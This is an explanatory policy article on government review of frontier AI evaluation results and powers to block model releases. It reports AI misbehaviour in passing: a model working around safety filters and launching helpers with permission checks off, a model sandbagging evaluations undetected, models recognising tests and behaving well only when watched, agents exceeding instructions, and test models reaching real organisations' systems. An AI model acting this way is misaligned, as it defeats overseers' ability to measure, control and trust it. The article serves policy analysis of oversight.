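# Government access to AI evaluation results before release, and the power to block a model

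## What pre-release evaluations measure and what a power to block involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Before release, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test these models for abilities that could do great damage if misused, chiefly help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. They also test for signs of behavior the developer did not intend. Both kinds of test are called pre-deployment evaluations. The developer usually runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. The policy debate is about whether governments should see the results before release, and whether they should have a power to block, meaning legal authority to prevent a release or to restrict or withdraw a model that is already out.

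### From training to release

A developer first trains a model by feeding data through a very large number of specialised chips for months. Further training turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Engineers save copies ("snapshots") throughout this process, and testing starts on those while training continues. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then makes a final judgement of risk on the version it plans to release.

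The first users of a model are usually the developer's own staff, and this internal deployment can last a long time before anyone outside the company uses the model. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) says that the company deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally first, like its other frontier models, and that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Some models are never released. Axios reported in August, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), that Anthropic was making heavy use of an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Developers can also restrict internal use. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI came to think that Astra might reach the company's highest level for hacking ability, so it required the model to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, then restricted that use for a time before staff could widely use it as a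 coding agent.

Release means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, and it often begins with a few trusted partners. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with the same weights (the numbers that training produces). The general public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards, while vetted people and organisations get Mythos, which has some of them relaxed. Safeguards here are the measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks, such as trained refusals and filters.

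In a general release, customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, and the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The developer can tighten a filter the next day or shut the model off. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the trained parameters for download. Anyone with a copy can then run or alter the model, and no one can get the copies back. Some developers publish weights at launch, and others never do.

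A government could step in at any of these points, the earliest being before training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a sequence in which developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval in advance, as operators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Because no one knows before training what the model will be able to do, regulators use the amount of computation as a proxy. Belfield gives 10^26 arithmetic operations as the threshold that had emerged as a standard by 2024. A law could also attach conditions to internal deployment, much as OpenAI did for its own staff.

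Governments can also intervene later, as a model reaches people outside the developer. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, offers developers a voluntary arrangement under which the government gets access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do, and so possibly well before the public does. Belfield's last proposal is a "release gate" just before deployment, where a regulator who was not satisfied by independent tests could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. After general release, officials can still order a developer to cut off access, as the American government did with Fable 5 in June 2026. With open-weight models, however, intervention is useful only before the weights are uploaded.

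### What the tests measure

Capability tests measure how much a model could help someone who wanted to do harm. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

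To place Mythos 5.1 on this scale, Anthropic had panels of experts work through weapons scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts average 0.221. On a test of evading DNA-synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic doubts that this test is a good proxy for anything biologically viable and intends to drop it. For much of this work, the testers used an earlier "helpful-only" version without trained refusals, because a model that refuses to answer looks less able than it is.

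Anthropic concluded that it could not say with full confidence whether the model passes CB-1, that it would act as though it does, and that the model falls short of CB-2. Someone has to interpret the scores to reach such conclusions, and an official who received only the scores would have to do the same.

Cyber tests measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, covers a model that, with the right tools and access, can discover unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold, and released it on 3 September 2026 with stronger protections. In these companies' frameworks, crossing a threshold mostly triggers extra safeguards, so a company can still release a model that has crossed one.

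Tests of a model's safeguards matter a good deal, mainly because of jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI ran a fixed set of hostile prompts against Astra. Half came from an attacking program whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data, to check that the model had learned more than a list of known tricks. OpenAI also ran attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. In these tests, the model counts as successful over *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that resists 99% of attempts would survive 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). These tests were run on the model without the production filters that an attacker would also have to get past.

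The remaining tests assess alignment, meaning whether the model stays within what users have authorised, tells the truth about its work, and does not interfere with oversight. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs it worked around safety filters or launched helper programs with permission checks switched off, apparently to finish the user's task.

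Behavioural tests also help evaluators judge how far to trust the results of other tests. If a model deliberately underperformed in evaluations ("sandbagging"), its capability scores would all be too low. In an OpenAI experiment, Astra did this undetected when pushed to. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra misbehaves more than its predecessor when nobody pushes it, but cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

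### System cards and risk reports

Developers publish most of this in a system card, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defines as a technical report on how a company develops, evaluates and deploys an AI system. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Besides the tests above, it covers ordinary harms (self-harm, child safety, political bias), resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents, the model's possible welfare, and many general capability scores. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and used outside testers for some.

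Anthropic publishes a card with evaluation results alongside each release, so an official who relies on the public card learns the results at the same time as everyone else. Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI revised its card for Astra on three dates in September 2026, once to correct scores on a health test that it had misconfigured.

A risk report is broader and follows a different schedule. Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months, covering all its models, including those it runs only internally. For each kind of catastrophe, the report describes how the harm could happen, what the models can currently do, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic estimates this remaining risk both as what its own systems add to everyone else's and as what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The public version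 of the February report has a redacted appendix.

### Seeing, testing and stopping

Government oversight of a model's release covers at least three things: seeing the developer's evaluation results, testing the model directly, and being able to block the release.

METR is an independent evaluator, meaning a body other than the developer that tests models or reviews risk assessments. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It had no complaint about how the company presented its evidence, but objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. The review consisted of reading and criticising, and METR could recommend changes but not compel them.

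The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models itself. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. But the arrangement is voluntary, and CAISI has no authority to hold a model back if it finds something alarming.

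A minister who could order any online service offline on national security grounds could shut down a model because of a newspaper story, without reading the system card or trying the model.

Government testing can involve very different amounts of scrutiny, and a government that tests a model itself may still not see the developer's own results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes outside testers' access in terms of the model, information about it, and time. Model access ranges from "black-box" (the tester sends questions and reads answers) through "grey-box" (a limited view of the internals) to "white-box" (full access, including the ability to retrain the model). Testers may receive the developer's internal results and details of its safeguards, or almost no information. Charnock and colleagues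 note that AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Approval, notification and recall

Powers to block come in three common types. One is an approval regime, in which nobody may sell a product until an authority approves it. If the authority does not respond, the product stays off the market.

In a notification regime, the seller notifies the authority, waits for a set period and may then go ahead unless the authority acts.

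A recall power lets the authority order a product off the market, or restrict it, only after sales have begun. A developer can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own servers. Once the weights are public, a recall can stop further official downloads but does not affect the copies people already have.

Real systems often mix these, and a developer or a citizen learns little from the label alone. Six questions bring out the detail, and the following sections cover them for each case.

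1. What do officials see? It might be a summary, the full internal results, or the model itself, and they might see it before release or after.
2. Who decides? The power could sit with a technical agency, a minister, an intelligence service, a court, or the developer.
3. By what standard, and with what burden of proof? Either the developer must show that the model is safe enough or the government must show that it is too dangerous, and "enough" needs a definition.
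4. What is the default rule, meaning what does the law provide if the authority has not decided by its deadline?
5. What remedies exist? An authority may be able to refuse outright, attach conditions, limit who gets access, fine the developer or order a withdrawal.
6. Who can appeal, to whom, and does the model stay blocked in the meantime?

Under Executive Order 14409, officials get access to the model itself if the developer volunteers it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, uses a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". No official decides whether the model may be released, so there is no burden of proof on that point, and the developer is free to proceed once the period of access ends. The Federal Register text provides no penalty for declining to give access, and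 it states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. It also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's designation cannot appeal under the order.

### The position in December 2026

The European Union has legal powers to evaluate, restrict and recall models, and China requires a security assessment before a public launch. The United States has no federal statute that makes developers get permission to release a frontier model, and its arrangements are mostly voluntary. The administration finalised its testing framework under the June order in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).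 Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) nonetheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and two cases help explain why. The same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as apparently confined to a few American companies at the government's request. On 29 September, several large technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, outside auditors and board-level review, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Officials met signatories on 3 December to set dates. By the White House's account, reported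 in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

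## The arguments for letting officials see results and stop a release

People who want officials to help decide whether a frontier model is released give five main reasons. Some of these support only a right to see test results, and a power to block a release requires further argument.

### Harm to third parties

If a released model helps someone make a virus or attack a hospital's network, most of the victims will never have used it. The developer earns the revenue from the release but pays for at most part of the damage, because victims may be unable to trace an attack to a model and because no company can pay more than it owns. A company in that position will take risks that the people exposed to them would refuse. Someone who answers to those people should therefore be able to stop the release.

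In its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), the AI developer Anthropic calls for legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. The article also cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

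In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says companies should stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he does not think liability is enough alone. The essay is quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Amodei is answering the objection that official oversight is unnecessary because developers will take care if courts make them pay for the harm their models do to third parties. He seems right about the largest harms, since a court can only order compensation afterwards, from whatever the company has left.

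### Private knowledge and competition

A developer's staff run the tests, see the raw results and know which tests they skipped. They also work under time pressure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only the company knows about a bad result, and acting on it means losing ground to competitors, the company will be tempted to interpret the evidence in its own favor. So someone with no stake in the launch should see the results beforehand.

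thezvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's system card for Astra, resigned, saying that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough. Few outsiders are equipped to check the companies' work. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

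Amodei once took roughly the view that publication solves this problem without giving officials any special role. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* says he wanted transparency laws first, to supply the evidence for stricter rules later. It objects that his own forecast of powerful AI in one or two years leaves no time for that sequence. By June, Anthropic too was writing that transparency alone is no longer sufficient.

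Published reports also leave a lot out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them risks showing other developers how to go faster. If he is right, outsiders can weigh some of the most important evidence only in confidence. That supports confidential access, though not necessarily for a government. METR did see the evidence, but only because Anthropic invited it to.

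### What only governments know

How dangerous a model is depends partly on outside facts, such as which groups are seeking weapons and which power grids are easy to break into. Intelligence agencies know some of these facts but cannot share all of them with a company. A developer that decides on a release without this information will therefore sometimes make mistakes it could not have noticed. This reasoning fits the role that Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA.

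Hatheway thinks a review run by intelligence officials and influenced by large technology companies would be no better than leaving the choice to chief executives. It would also tend to neglect harms outside national security, such as loss of privacy. There is also a conflict of interest, because an agency that wants an ability for itself is a poor judge of who else should have it. In April 2026, thezvi worried in *Claude Mythos* that the government might try to take that model's hacking abilities for offensive use. A government could reduce this conflict by letting the intelligence service advise and a civilian body decide. It could also brief a few company employees with security clearances, so the government's classified knowledge is a reason to exchange information but only a weak reason for a veto.

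### Releases that cannot be undone

The law mostly lets people act first and punishes them if they do damage. That works when the damage is limited and repairable. But no one can recall published weights or make an attacker forget a weapon design, so the check for harms of this kind has to come before release.

This argument is weaker for most frontier models, because they stay on servers where the developer can shut them off. It is a good reason to check open-weight models before release, along with the few closed models that could do lasting damage in their first days, but not to make every new chatbot wait for approval. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. An attacker with one day's access could have kept whatever the model found, even if Anthropic then shut it off.

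### Seeing without being able to act

If officials find a problem in the results, the company may lose sales or its lead over rivals by fixing it. When the loss is large enough, a company that is free to ignore the finding will sometimes do so. Officials who see the results therefore also need the authority to act on them. Hatheway argues that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. METR, for example, judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, but could not compel a change.

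However, companies often do fix what testers find, and they may be franker with a tester who cannot punish them. Mowshowitz offers some evidence for the second point. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another as its own policy, and he infers that a company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". A statute could require companies to hand over their internal documents, which would help a little. In any case, if companies are frank only while nobody can act on what they disclose, their frankness is least useful when the results are bad.

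### When developers held back their own models

Companies have used their discretion over releases better than a cynic would expect. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to cybersecurity firms under Project Glasswing so they could patch important software. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei later wrote that the company had models of this class in February and made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

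On 28 September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Scripps News. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

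On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

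Opponents of a power to block releases can fairly say that these companies stopped although no statute required it, and that at least one gave up something valuable by stopping. The people who made the decisions also knew the models well.

Supporters object that each company chose its own bar and decides for itself when it has met it. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 went on sale on schedule on 9 November. The newsletter accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. One company's restraint also does not bind the others. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's written policy offers little assurance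 about the next case because, as thezvi observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company can change it at any time.

The public hears about models that companies held back, but has no list of models that companies should have held back but released. Three good decisions are therefore weak evidence of how often companies decide well. Amodei himself writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

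### A rule for when to block

Blocking a safe model wastes its benefits, and releasing a dangerous one causes harm. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that blocking a dangerous model would avert, and D the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing has an expected cost of pH. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

pH > (1 − p)D, which rearranges to p > D/(H + D).

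If D is 1 billion dollars and H is 100 billion, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. An official who thinks the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous should block it, even though it is almost certainly safe.

The rule can also be used to quantify the argument about third parties. Suppose the developer bears the whole 1 billion dollar cost of delay but would pay only 10 billion of the 100 billion in damage. Its threshold for blocking a release is then 1/11, or about 9%. It would therefore be in the developer's interest to release a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, even though everyone else would be better off if the model were blocked.

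The rule is hard to apply because people disagree about its inputs, and estimates of danger range from very low to very high. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, thinks that building AI as fast as possible would make an AI takeover roughly as likely as not, according to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. These views all concern the whole course of AI, whereas the rule needs p, the chance that one particular model is dangerous.

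H is disputed because it counts only the harm that blocking prevents. If a rival will publish a similar model in six months, most of the harm may happen anyway. If H is 10 billion dollars instead of 100 billion, the threshold rises from about 1% to 9%. D depends on how long the hold lasts. If a year's delay costs 1 billion dollars, a month costs roughly 83 million. With H at 100 billion, the threshold then falls below 0.1%, provided a month is long enough to find and fix the danger. So the rule supports a short hold for further testing much more readily than an outright refusal.

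### Whether tests can carry the decision

Officials have to estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous, and evaluations are their main source of evidence. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous and that a test is right 90% of the time, for dangerous and safe models alike. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the 5 dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones, so about two thirds of the 14 flagged models will be safe.

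Whether a test with this many false alarms should decide a release depends on the stakes. A flagged model has a 32% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 1% threshold, while an unflagged one has a chance of about 0.6% (0.5 out of 86), which is below it. Without the test, every model would have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the rule would block them all. The test's main benefit in this example is that it clears 86 models for release, though it also holds back nine or ten safe ones. Drug regulators face the same trade-off between approving harmful products and blocking safe ones.

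The example changes if the test catches only half of the dangerous models. Then 2.5 of the 88 unflagged models are dangerous, or nearly 3%, and a clean result is no longer enough to clear a model. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether evaluations catch most of the dangerous models.

There are several reasons to doubt test results. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves well only under observation will pass. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August risk report. A second test of the same kind would not help much, because the model would probably recognise that one too. Some tests have become too easy to distinguish one model from the next, including Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research,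 according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Results can also shift with details such as the order of the answer options, according to Anthropic guidance described in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Testing also carries some risk, since models have reached real organisations' systems from tests run for Anthropic (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases) and by AISI (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

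Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Most tests of AI research ability use tasks that a computer can check, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. A regulator who relied on the easily scored tests might block a model that is less able than it looks.

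METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what an expert reader can learn from this evidence. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

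The review is relevant to a power to block for two reasons. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because of examples the company withheld from the public version, so an official with only that version would have been too reassured. Also, a judgement of low risk based on limited capability will become outdated as models improve, perhaps quite soon.

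Thresholds are also hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A law that tied government action to the threshold would have turned that disagreement into a legal dispute.

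All this makes it unwise to block or approve models automatically based on a test score. It is less clearly a reason to deny officials the power to block a release, because a company deciding alone relies on the same tests.

### Political misuse and capture

Officials who can block a release could use that power to punish a company they dislike or help one they favour. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The worry has some basis. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer within hours, a few months after the company had clashed with the Pentagon, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next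 Decade*. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses the secrecy of the White House's testing framework, which would make favouritism harder to prove.

But the June order came without any statute on releasing frontier models. If no law gives officials the power to block a release, they may still try to block one with whatever powers they have, with no published standard and no clear route of appeal. Anthropic's proposal couples the power with safeguards against misuse, but a standard strict enough to stop a vindictive official can also stop a conscientious one. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, made that complaint about a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress.

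Regulated companies could also come to steer the regulator, a problem known as capture. Le Pogam argues that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and shut out competitors. Anthropic would apply its proposed rules only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies with over 500 million dollars in AI-related revenue or over 1 billion in AI research spending. This would spare Argil and almost every other start-up, though a firm growing towards those figures would face the compliance costs just as it began to compete. The thresholds also wouldn't stop the agency from hiring from developers and borrowing their methods if most people who can judge a frontier model work for one. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes with their own computers and funding separate from commercial pressure, but it would take years to build.

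### Delay for defenders, and models out of reach

Blocking a model keeps it from people who would use it well, such as a hospital's security team or a biologist. Anthropic's own biology filters give some idea of how restrictions affect legitimate users. Amodei says the company wants the filters to miss almost nothing, so they stop a significant number of legitimate requests, biologists joke about how restrictive they are, and competitors use this as a selling point against Anthropic. For cyber abilities, a full block could backfire by leaving known kinds of flaw unpatched until some other model found them. A limited release is the natural way to avoid these problems. Under Project Glasswing, defenders got the model months before the public did, and Amodei says many companies secured their systems in that time. This would have been impossible if officials could only approve or block a release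 outright.

An American or European authority has little power over a model built in China, and none over weights that people have already downloaded. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, blocking a dangerous American model delays the danger by about that long. How useful that delay is depends on what defenders do with it. Belfield suggests extending the rules' reach by requiring companies to accept oversight before they can get large numbers of advanced chips. That might work on a company still trying to build a data centre, but it would not affect a model that already exists.

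### Danger before release

A check at release can also come too late. Developers use their most capable models internally for months before release, and thieves can steal the weights during that time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of this period, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. The stakes grow as models do more of the work of building their successors. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, and METR found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

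This objection is about the timing of the check, and it supports more oversight. Belfield would have regulators review a risk assessment before a large training run, and perhaps eventually require approval for the run. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait longer. Such rules are harder to enforce than a check before release, because everyone can see a release but only the company can see what its staff are using a model for. Anthropic also decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety work, which it exempts from the wait.

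### Resilience as the alternative

Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever any one government does, so they want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part. They say resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it, is the most neglected of these defences and must become central.

In its June proposals, Anthropic recommends guarding against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for novel outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and suppressing airborne transmission. For cybersecurity, it recommends hardening the software the internet runs on and replacing old systems in critical infrastructure. It admits that the equivalent measures for loss of control are much less developed.

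Unlike a block, these measures also work against foreign models, open-weight models and models that no one flagged. They reduce H, the harm in the decision rule, which raises the probability of danger at which blocking makes sense. If better defences cut the harm from $100 billion to $10 billion, an official could allow a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, even though blocking it would have been right before.

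Putting resilience first is compatible with keeping officials informed. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, endorses transparency, independent audits and government capacity to track AI. People still disagree about how much to rely on holding models back. Replacing a hospital's old software takes years, while a dangerous model could arrive within months, and Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing the pace of change can give society valuable time. They object to people for whom preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

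## Voluntary government testing in the United States and Britain

Government bodies in the United States and Britain test frontier models before release, but they depend on developers to give them access voluntarily. Between October 2023 and January 2025, large American developers also had to report their own test results to the federal government. Since then, officials have mostly relied on developers to share results voluntarily.

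### From Bletchley to the May 2026 agreements

In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Several governments and leading developers there backed the idea that governments should help test models before and after release, but none took on a binding obligation. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same time and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Leading developers have since voluntarily let it test unreleased models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

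In Executive Order 14110, signed two days before the summit, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The companies had to describe the training, their protection of the weights and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The reporting duty let officials demand results but gave them no power to stop a release.

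The reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Congress had never written the requirement into a statute of its own, so the president could end it without Congress.

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In June 2025 the Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department said its new duties included guarding against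 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

CAISI kept testing models, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements. In the autumn it changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence".

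### How a test runs

A test starts when the developer gives CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also cover tests after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce of experts that CAISI convenes. When it started in November 2024, its members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Their involvement partly supplies the information about attackers and targets that companies lack. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, although CAISI's own job is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI's mandate is to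 focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that does not include misalignment.

CAISI's announcement sets no minimum length for a test. A rushed test, such as the one AISI ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a few days, is more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

The findings go to the developer and to officials. NIST hopes they will drive "voluntary product improvements", but the developer can fix the problem, mention it in the system card or do nothing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

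CAISI used to publish some of this work, but in June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented its new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was not total, as CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, and the centre is still issuing guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

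### What testers have found

The American and British institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. For the cyber part, the American team gave the model 40 public hacking challenges, in which a contestant has to break into a practice system or crack a code. o1 solved 18 (45%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The four-task gap could be due to chance. The institutes also warned that their testing was limited by time and resources. They did not say whether OpenAI should release the model, and no rule defined what score would have been too high.

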